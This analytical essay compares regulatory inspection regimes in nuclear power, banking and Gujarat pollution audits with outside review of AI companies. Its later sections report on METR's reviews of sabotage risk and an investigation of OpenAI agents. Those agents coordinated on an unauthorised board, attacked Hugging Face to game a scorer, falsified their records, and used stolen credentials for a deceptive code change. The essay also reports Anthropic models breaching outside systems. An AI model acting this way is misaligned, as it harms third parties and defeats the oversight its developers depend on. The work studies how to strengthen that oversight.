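Inspectors can't fine a plant or shut it down on their own authority. They report safety problems to the plant's operators and to their own managers, who oversee the agency's decisions about how serious a problem is and whether to take enforcement action against the company. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* tells inspectors to brief their supervisors before presenting findings at a closing meeting with the plant, and to avoid personal interpretations of the rules.

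This division of labour protects a plant from an inspector with a grudge, and inspectors don't have to punish people they see every day. But the officials who can act rely on someone else's account of the problem, and a warning may lose urgency each time another person passes it on.

### What JPMorgan's examiners missed

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay their debts. Its positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man who placed them the "London Whale". JPMorgan's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had about 65 examiners stationed at the bank.

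*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) found that the bank had kept the OCC from seeing the portfolio for years by leaving it out of routine reports. In January 2012 the bank told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but the portfolio tripled by the end of March. In inspection game terms, the OCC's audit frequency was close to 100%, but its chance of detecting this problem was low because the bank controlled what the reports contained.

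The OCC, the bank's supervisor, shares the blame. It mostly missed the danger, partly because it didn't examine the evidence it had. In the first four months of 2012 the unit exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times, and the OCC received reports of the breaches but did not investigate them. The OCC had also told the unit in 2010 to document its investment decisions better, but did not check whether the unit had done so.

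The New York Fed came closer to detecting the problem. In 2014 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reported that New York Fed staff had recognised the unit's risks years earlier and planned to examine it. They never carried out the examinations, and they did not discuss the planned work with the OCC. The inspector general partly blamed the loss of knowledge when staff changed jobs in a 2011 reorganisation. The reorganisation was meant to give supervisors a fuller understanding of each bank, but frequent staff changes can leave them knowing less. The inspector general could not say whether the examinations would have uncovered the problem.

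### What inspectors misunderstood at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the hot, pressurised water inside.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors knew about acid deposits on the lid and air filters clogged by the acid. They didn't realise that these could be signs of serious corrosion, so they didn't fully pass on what they had seen. Better access would have helped little, because the inspectors lacked the knowledge to interpret the evidence they already had.

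The company also made false statements to the NRC. FirstEnergy, whose subsidiary ran the plant, later agreed to pay $28 million to settle the matter with prosecutors.

Officials at the NRC's headquarters made a different mistake. According to the agency's inspector general, the resident inspectors had not understood what they saw, but headquarters officials knew that lids at similar plants had cracked. In late 2001 they drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year, then let the plant run until mid-February. The inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced this decision, and that the agency seemed to expect absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant. The NRC's chairman disputed the criticism.

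Since 2005 the NRC has emphasised in its manual that inspectors must not track or chart trends in minor issues, a rule that fits poorly with this history. The rule may stop inspectors from bothering plants about trivial problems, but a filter that keeps clogging looks minor until someone asks why it happens so often. The same danger exists at an AI company, where many small failures of a safeguard could together matter more than any one of them.

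### What supervisors saw and left alone

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The following month, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the Fed's oversight of the bank.

Supervisors were slow to recognise the bank's weaknesses as it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but a new team then found many of them. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Yet supervisors had noticed problems with its management of interest-rate risk in three successive annual examinations before they issued a formal finding in November 2022. They also began preparing a confidential agreement in August 2022 and had not delivered it seven months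 later.

Barr found that supervisors had felt pressure to gather more and more evidence before acting, much as the NRC's inspector general had found at Davis-Besse. Barr was reviewing his own agency and partly blamed policies that predated him, so his account needed checking. The Government Accountability Office also found that the regulators had identified the risks but had been too slow to escalate them. The Federal Reserve's main failure was not acting in time on the risks it had seen, though it also underestimated how quickly the bank could collapse.

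Earlier evidence from the New York Fed suggests why examiners hesitate. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what the Fed's supervisors had missed before the financial crisis. Staff he interviewed described excessive deference to the banks and a fear of contradicting superiors. Examiners sought consensus, which delayed decisions and weakened their criticism. One person told him they could see regulatory capture within three weeks of starting the job.

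Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed two years later as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", but the team did little more than ask questions about it. Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to soften this finding before they dismissed her.

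The New York Fed rejected her account, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. Her recordings cover one team over a few months, so they can't show how common such caution was. But they support Beim's description, and if both are right, examiners saw problems and either left them alone or played them down.

A right to publish would have helped most in these last two cases. If Silicon Valley Bank's customers had known about its 31 open findings, the bank might have had to fix its problems sooner, though customers might also have withdrawn their money sooner. Publication would have done little at Davis-Besse, where the people with the evidence didn't recognise its importance. AI evaluators could easily fail in the same way.

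### What supervisors catch

A fair assessment of resident supervision includes its successes as well as its failures. The large companies under the New York Fed resolved, to examiners' satisfaction, about 790 of the 1,500 matters that examiners raised between 2011 and 2014. Some of these were probably minor, and the banks might have fixed others anyway. But examiners require more than a promise to improve before they close a matter. They may test the fix themselves or use the work of the bank's internal auditors, and they consider whether it will last.

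Nuclear inspectors also find problems. An unnamed NRC employee told CNN that "We have found stuff the plants did not find", and described some of the discoveries as significant for safety. The employee had an obvious reason to defend inspections that the agency was proposing to cut. Still, nuclear inspectors' successes are easier to check than bank examiners', because the NRC publishes most of its inspection reports.

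Secrecy hides most of bank supervisors' successes. Even without it, they would be hard to recognise, since nobody can be sure that a bank would have failed if examiners had not made it hold more cash. The bank has no reason to publicise its weakness, and journalists have no collapse to report. A failure, by contrast, leads to an official inquiry that opens the supervisors' files, so the public sees a very unrepresentative sample of their work. Comparing many banks under different levels of supervision gives better evidence of what supervisors achieve than either the failures or the supervisors' own accounts.

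The sample also makes supervisors look better than they are, because inquiries follow disasters and rarely reveal cases in which a supervisor missed a danger and the company was lucky. Davis-Besse might have been such a case if the workers had repaired the lid without anyone asking how long the acid had been leaking.

### Remedies against capture

Rotation is the most common remedy. The Federal Reserve limits the leaders of its teams at large banks to five years, apart from special exceptions, and the New York Fed extends the limit to other team members. Its team leaders stayed only 2.3 years on average between 2000 and 2014, so the limit can't have forced many of them to leave. The loss of knowledge when they left may have been a greater problem than their familiarity with the bank.

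In September 2025 the NRC raised the maximum time an inspector can stay at one plant from seven years to ten because it was struggling to fill the jobs (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Commissioner Hanson voted in favour partly because inspectors live near their plants, so a forced move usually means the whole family has to move (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). In 2025 seven of the resident offices were less than 90% staffed, an improvement on earlier years.

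The commissioners also ordered a study of how this and related changes affect recruitment and retention. They did not ask for a study of the effect on inspectors' independence, which the limit was meant to protect. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had investigated inconsistent guidance on the length of postings and on objectivity.

Inspectors must also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, so they can compare it with their own plant. This costs much less than relocating an inspector, but is easy to drop when time is short. In 2025, the NRC missed its target for giving inspectors this varied experience and blamed a government shutdown. The NRC also discourages inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with those employees.

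The New York Fed's supervisory teams used to spend about 90% of their hours at the banks they oversaw. By 2014 the share had fallen to around 55%, and the Fed was moving the teams permanently to its own offices so that they would share information with one another and be more independent. Nuclear inspectors can't move off-site in the same way, because they have to check valves and pipes in person.

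Another safeguard is to have someone else check the inspector's work. The NRC's managers must watch each of their inspectors on site at least once a year, if practicable, and assess their objectivity in writing. They look for hostility towards a plant as well as favouritism, and senior managers ask the plants for their opinion of the agency's work. Asking the plants can expose a bullying inspector, but it also lets a company complain about a demanding one to the people who decide on promotions. A second reviewer corrects capture only if they are less deferential than the inspector, and Segarra says that at the New York Fed it was her superiors who softened the criticism.

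Specialist teams from the NRC's regional offices bring a fresher view, but plants will see less of them. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved changes that will cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, whose reviews are supposed to allow smaller and less frequent regional inspections. The NRC will also send the teams that check how plants find and fix their own problems only every three years, with two fewer members. The agency justifies the cuts by citing the industry's strong safety record, but they will make oversight more dependent on the resident inspectors, who are the most exposed to capture.

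Rules about pay and later employment address the most obvious financial incentives for examiners to be lenient. A bank can't change its examiners' salaries, and federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the agency. This prevents the bank from rewarding leniency with an immediate job, but a year is a short part of a career, and the bank can still offer a job later.

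An agency can also come to depend on a company even if none of the agency's employees do. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress later abolished, received 12% to 15% of its revenue from fees paid by Washington Mutual, according to another inquiry by the Senate subcommittee. The agency was lenient with the bank until the bank failed in 2008. An AI regulator funded by fees from a handful of developers would be even more dependent, unless the law required each developer to pay and didn't let any of them choose a different regulator.

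Nobody has shown how much any single remedy reduces capture, partly because agencies tend to introduce several at once and can't observe leniency directly. The best evidence about examiners' willingness to speak up comes from the Federal Reserve's inspector general, who found in November 2016, seven years after Beim's report, that this willingness still varied between regional branches and even between teams in the same branch. Leadership explained much of the difference, so an evaluator that wants honest findings should pay as much attention to who runs its team at an AI company as to how long the team stays there.

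## Field experiments and statistical studies of outside supervision

Supervisors spend most of their time on the companies that worry them, so the companies they watch closely are often in the worst condition, and a simple comparison with other companies can make supervision look harmful. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers have to find companies that received more or less of it for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. Economists have found such reasons in two lotteries among Indian factories, the ranking of American banks within their districts, the relocation of a regulator's office, and a timetable that alternates state and federal bank examiners.

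### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a reformed system in 2009 and 2010. The experiment covered all 473 factories subject to the audit rules in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to the reformed system. The table compares the two systems and their results for particulates, a harmful air pollutant.

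| | Ordinary audits (240 factories) | Reformed audits (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The factory | A lottery |
| Who pays, and how much | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | An independent team repeats a random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Share of auditors' readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
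| Share of independent readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Textile factories were the most common kind in the sample, and an honest audit of one cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Factories paid much less than that, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

To find out how often auditors misreported pollution, the researchers sent engineering college staff to measure the same pollutants at the same places without warning. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, but the college staff found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The reforms reduced these false reports by about 80%, though the table shows that some auditors still favoured readings just under the limit.

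Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. Comparing each firm's reports under the two systems, the researchers found that firms reported a reading within the limits 18 percentage points less often at factories under the reformed system, where their income didn't depend on the factory. The improvement therefore didn't require replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

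Under Gujarat's ordinary system, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. These rules achieved little while factories chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone repeated the measurements. Proposals for AI auditors include similar rules on accreditation and rotation.

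Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They suspect that most parts would do little alone. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated his readings, and an auditor who wanted the factory to hire him again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The bonus probably had a separate effect, because reported pollution in the reformed group jumped just as the bonus began. However, every auditor in that group became eligible for it at the same time, so the evidence for its effect is weaker than for the package's.

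About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at both groups of factories. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the ordinary system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

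The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which could cut their pollution a great deal and still exceed the limits. These factories probably cut the most because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. In the inspection game, the reforms raised the chance of detection for every factory, but the penalty was large only for the worst polluters.

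The reformed system cost about $1,300 gross per factory and, on a tentative estimate, brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. The benefit estimate rests on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people who repeated the readings might have started to collude with the auditors.

### More visits, and who decides where to go

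The same economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat, on inspections by the regulator's own staff. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes the design in its summary *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. A lottery assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting factories to receive extra inspections and left the other 479 as a comparison group. Each factory in the first group was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The regulator could not choose where the extra visits went. Factories assigned extra inspections received more than twice as many inspections as those in the comparison group.

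Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the extra inspections increased compliance only slightly. The random visits uncovered fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator planned itself. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of the factories less than once a year but might inspect the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The lottery sent many of the extra inspectors to factories where they were unlikely to find violations the regulator would punish severely.

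The experiment increased the number of inspections and removed the regulator's discretion at the same time, so its results alone can't separate the effects of the two changes. Duflo and colleagues estimated them separately with a model in which the regulator uses a rough signal of each factory's pollution to decide where inspections will reduce it most. In the model, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure is simulated, so it depends on the model being roughly right. The researchers also concluded that the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

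Under Townsend's theory, audits should be random, and the two Gujarat experiments suggest where randomness is most useful. Repeating readings at random worked well as part of the audit reforms, because auditors could not know which readings someone would check. Sending inspectors to factories at random used up visits that would have done more good elsewhere. A supervisor at an AI company could likewise use its judgment to choose which projects to examine, then pick at random which of the company's answers to verify.

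### Banks that receive more attention

Supervision may also burden a company. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on this, using records of how American bank supervisors spent their time. Supervisors concentrate on large, complex or risky banks, so the researchers needed banks that received extra attention for some other reason. They used a bank's size rank within its Federal Reserve district, one of 12 in the country. A bank with $20 billion in assets might be among the largest in one district and far down the list in another.

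The five largest banking companies in a district receive 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than companies of similar size outside the top five, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog. A company's rank depends partly on the size of the other companies in its district, so similar companies can receive different amounts of supervision depending on where they are based. Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked companies with similar ones elsewhere and attributed the remaining differences to supervision.

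The more closely supervised banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This is some evidence against the usual objection to putting supervisors inside AI companies, which is that they will slow a company down.

However, every bank in the comparison already had supervisors, so the result shows the effect of more supervision rather than the effect of introducing it. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. A district's leading bank may have more cautious managers because of its local prominence, and researchers could then mistake the effects of their caution for effects of supervision. Growth and profit are also crude measures of what a company loses under supervision. A bank could abandon a promising idea because its examiners disliked it and still grow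 as fast as its rivals, so the finding doesn't settle Aghion and Tirole's worry about initiative. An AI company might suffer more from delay than a bank, because it can lose its lead over competitors in a few months.

### When the examiners left

The opposite case, a sudden loss of supervision, occurred in the American South in the 1980s. The regional office that supervised thrifts (savings and loan associations, which mainly lend to home buyers) received orders to move from Little Rock to Dallas as quickly as possible. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision department quit rather than relocate. Most of the 11 who stayed did administrative work. Only two were field agents, who split almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

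Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) used this exodus as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*. Thrifts in the region still had to follow the same rules as those elsewhere, but hardly anyone was checking whether they did. They made riskier loans, grew faster, and relied more on low-quality capital, which offers weak protection against losses. They also became more likely to fail. The failures cost more than they should have, partly because the short-staffed regulator took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

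In 1986 the national regulator sent 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts to the region for six weeks of intensive work, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche. In an earlier version of their article, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) found that the thrifts stopped taking on extra risk after the reinforcements arrived. Risk-taking rose when the examiners left and stopped rising when others replaced them, which makes it more likely that supervision was responsible.

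A regional recession could have produced part of this pattern. Manela (2018), in slides discussing the study, listed this among the problems such research has to overcome, since a bad economy can increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) therefore looked at similar lenders under a different supervisor, which a recession should also have affected, and found none of the same changes. And the staff left because of the order to move, not because of anything the thrifts had done.

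Kandrac and Schlusche provide some of the best evidence that examiners affect how companies behave even when the rules stay the same. But thrifts may have responded more strongly than other companies would. The government insured their deposits, so the owners kept the profits from a successful gamble while the insurance fund covered many of the losses from a failed one. AI developers are in a similar position when outsiders would bear most of the harm from an accident.

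Kandrac and Schlusche's results also complicate the encouraging finding that supervision doesn't slow banks down. Thrifts grew faster without it, so supervision must have been holding back at least some growth. The two studies are compatible if normal supervision already prevents the most reckless growth and a few more hours have no further effect. In that case, AI companies, which are starting with almost no supervision, might well lose some growth when it begins, though the public would be better off without part of that growth.

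### Two examiners for one bank

State-chartered banks in the United States have both a state and a federal supervisor. For many of these banks, the two take turns examining the bank on a timetable fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that each supervisor gave the same bank, using data from 1996 to 2010 on banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Neither the bank nor the supervisors can choose whose turn it is, and comparing each bank with itself removes lasting differences between banks, such as size or line of business.

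Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, although both applied the same rules. State examiners raised ratings more often, which reversed some of these downgrades. Banks also reported worse loans when federal examiners were in charge.

Banks were more likely to end up in severe distress where the state was more lenient relative to federal examiners, according to a 2013 version described by Agarwal and colleagues. Tougher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, but this finding suggests that state examiners missed or excused some real weaknesses. The researchers attributed the gap between state and federal ratings to states' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no evidence that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of working for them later.

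The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself, because it changed as the research developed. The first draft, by Agarwal and colleagues (2012), suggested that industry capture explained some of the differences in leniency between states. The association of state bank regulators commented on that draft in a letter (CSBS 2012). A supervisor can evidently be lenient without expecting any personal reward. State officials may likewise be reluctant to criticise AI companies if their state depends heavily on them for jobs and taxes.

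The 2012 draft also reported that banks earned a lower return on their assets under federal examiners. Some of this apparent cost of strict supervision may only reflect more honest accounting. A bank reports a lower profit when it admits that a borrower has stopped paying, although the loan was just as bad before. Similarly, an AI company that reported more security incidents after an evaluator arrived might only be finding or recording more of them.

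### Applying the results to AI companies

The evidence is strongest on auditor independence. The first Gujarat experiment randomly assigned changes to auditors' incentives, and both the auditors' reports and the factories' behaviour improved. AI companies and their evaluators could adopt most of that design. A body outside the companies could assign evaluators, pay them fixed fees from a common fund, and have a second evaluator repeat some of the work. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments should probably last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as evaluators of frontier developers certainly do.

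More frequent visits are harder to justify. Doubling inspections in Gujarat achieved little, but removing nearly all of the examiners in the American South did great damage. Most of the benefit may come from the first few visits. If so, a supervisor should give every frontier developer some attention before adding visits at any one of them. It should also make additional visits where it has reason to expect trouble.

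None of the five studies tests a supervisor that can only observe and publish its findings. Gujarat's auditors come closest, because they had no power over the factories, but their reports went to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. The bank examiners could rely on their agencies' powers. The studies therefore support keeping the inspector separate from the authority that punishes, but they offer little reason to think that inspection is enough without such an authority. They also didn't measure how strongly customers, investors or courts respond to a critical report.

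Claims about AI safety are much harder to verify than pollution readings. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, usually about ten days later, and compare the result with a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre. A second AI evaluator can repeat a test, but there is no agreed limit for how dangerous a model may be. A model that passes both times may be harmless, or the test may have failed to reveal what it can do.

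Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could also run its filters properly just for that day. Unannounced visits solve much of that problem, but they may not work on an AI model that recognises a test from its content, even if the company gets no warning.

Bank ratings involve more judgment than chimney readings, but researchers can check them against later outcomes, because there are thousands of banks and enough of them get into trouble to show whether lenient ratings came before distress. Researchers have little to check an AI evaluator's favourable reports against, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and the worst accidents that supervision is meant to prevent have not happened.

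There are too few AI companies for researchers to get a clear answer by assigning some to strict supervision and others to light supervision. They could instead run smaller experiments inside a company. For example, a second evaluator could repeat the work behind a randomly chosen fifth of the first evaluator's findings, and researchers could record how often the two disagree. This would show whether evaluators report what they find, though not whether their tests measure the right dangers. It would work best for claims that can be checked against records, such as whether a promised test took place or how much compute a project used.

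## What outside reviewers have found inside AI companies

The fullest published reviews of AI companies' internal operations come from the evaluator METR and mostly concern Anthropic. In 2025 METR checked the argument in a single report. By the autumn of 2026 it had spent 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers.

### One report and a checklist, 2025

In a pilot report on sabotage risk, written in the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR examined that argument from 20 August to 28 October.

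A small METR team read the unredacted report, a critique of it by an Anthropic team, and samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic also let METR ask Apollo Research what it had seen in its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions behind its review and asked whether the company could confirm each one. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately try to do badly on tests. METR made lying riskier by asking Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. It also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, but METR had completed only one such interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers,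 which offers some reassurance, though a single interview is limited evidence.

The checklist did expose one mistake. Developers can reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer, and a model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that only looks harmless. Anthropic first told METR that it had done a negligible amount of this training on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

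METR agreed that the risk was very low. It still listed three significant and nine minor problems with the argument, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. Its main objection was that a model could have bad aims without writing about them, so innocent-looking reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective training compute from earlier models to Opus 4, although they mattered to its view of what the model could do.

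Anthropic also revised its documents during two later reviews. In March 2026 METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had sent a new draft after the first. In the second version, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and called several supporting claims weak. Part of its confidence came from public evidence, since it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research, and again expected the company to change its public report. Anthropic deserves credit for these revisions, though revising a report is much easier than changing the company's plans.

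### Four companies at once, May 2026

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models internally. METR studied what the models could do, whether they did what their developers intended, and how the companies monitored them.

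backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own announcement, explains the procedure. METR could read the models' chains of thought during its tests. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence METR could use in the public one. METR arranged its six main findings as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running a small group of agents without people knowing.

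These terms let a company keep an awkward fact out of the public report but not out of its private one. The private report is useful to a company that wants to fix the problem, but it puts no outside pressure on a company that doesn't. Because METR reviewed four companies at once, it could also compare them, as Wills recommends that public supervisors do.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026

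Less than two months after METR published that warning, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reconstructs what happened.

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks. It intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 began communicating on an unauthorised message board. They had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

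The trouble seems to have started with tasks that had no solution. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents given one of these looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. Some coordinated many others, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own results but would inform the group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined in anyway.

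OpenAI had planned for the reviewers to spend two days at its offices, starting on the evening of 29 July. They worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording what one agent had done and written. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back for two days in early August. Their second draft still noted gaps, so OpenAI invited them for another two days in the middle of the month and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. The right to publish probably helped, because a company has good reason to fill a gap that is about to be reported publicly.

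The reviewers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request any data they wanted. They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
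4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI had asked for the last question. On the fifth question, the reviewers found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own records and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries.

The agreement excluded several questions that matter more for the future, including how training had produced this behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. It also covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that agents continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July. METR had proposed in July that outside investigators trace the causes of such incidents and judge the developer's remedies. The Decoder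 reports that METR expected such a full investigation to take weeks or months.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. OpenAI also commented on tone and emphasis, and the reviewers made some changes in response. They disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. METR accepted only its usual free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000 in this case.

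Outsiders can't easily tell what OpenAI learned from the review, because OpenAI was still investigating and both sides were revising their understanding. OpenAI used the reviewers' work in its own report. The company had already slowed its frontier development when the two reports appeared, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), so the reviewers' published findings did not cause the slowdown.

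### When AI reads the evidence

The records of the Hugging Face attack were too long for three people to read. There were 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to several million tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process, which average about three-quarters of an English word). Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, or 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each one and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

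The reviewers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched and summarised the transcripts and picked out passages for people to read. Their analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, so the reviewers could not check all of it either.

Wijk and colleagues report that one AI reader left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

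The AI readers' bias towards the agents they were reading about may have been a worse problem than their errors, because a biased summary is harder to spot than a missing number. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the agent's point of view. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers had a second AI reader check the case, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying.

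GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The reviewers noticed no lies in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had misled them and were not confident they would have caught it. An outside team could use another developer's model, though a company might object to sending its most sensitive records to a rival's system.

The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of why the agents acted as they did. The reviewers chose 100 messages at random and searched their records for the action that had produced each one. From this, they estimated that the records held slightly over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. This check doesn't show how much the AI readers missed in the records they had. To measure that, people would need to read a random selection of passages in full and compare their notes with the AI summaries, much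 as the second team in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings.

Even so, Wijk and colleagues say they could not have investigated the incident in the available time without AI. They learned a lot in six days, but a team working without AI on a simpler case could have been more certain of its findings.

### The incident Anthropic found while preparing for METR

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company found the incidents by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts.

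Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that that search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while compiling transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

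METR's contribution was to ask for the records. Anthropic discovered its own mistake because of an outsider's request, as it had with the checklist in 2025. This may be the most efficient way for a small team to be useful, since the company does most of the work, but it depends on the company being honest. If Anthropic had wanted to hide the fourth incident, it could have left out those transcripts, and METR might never have known they existed.

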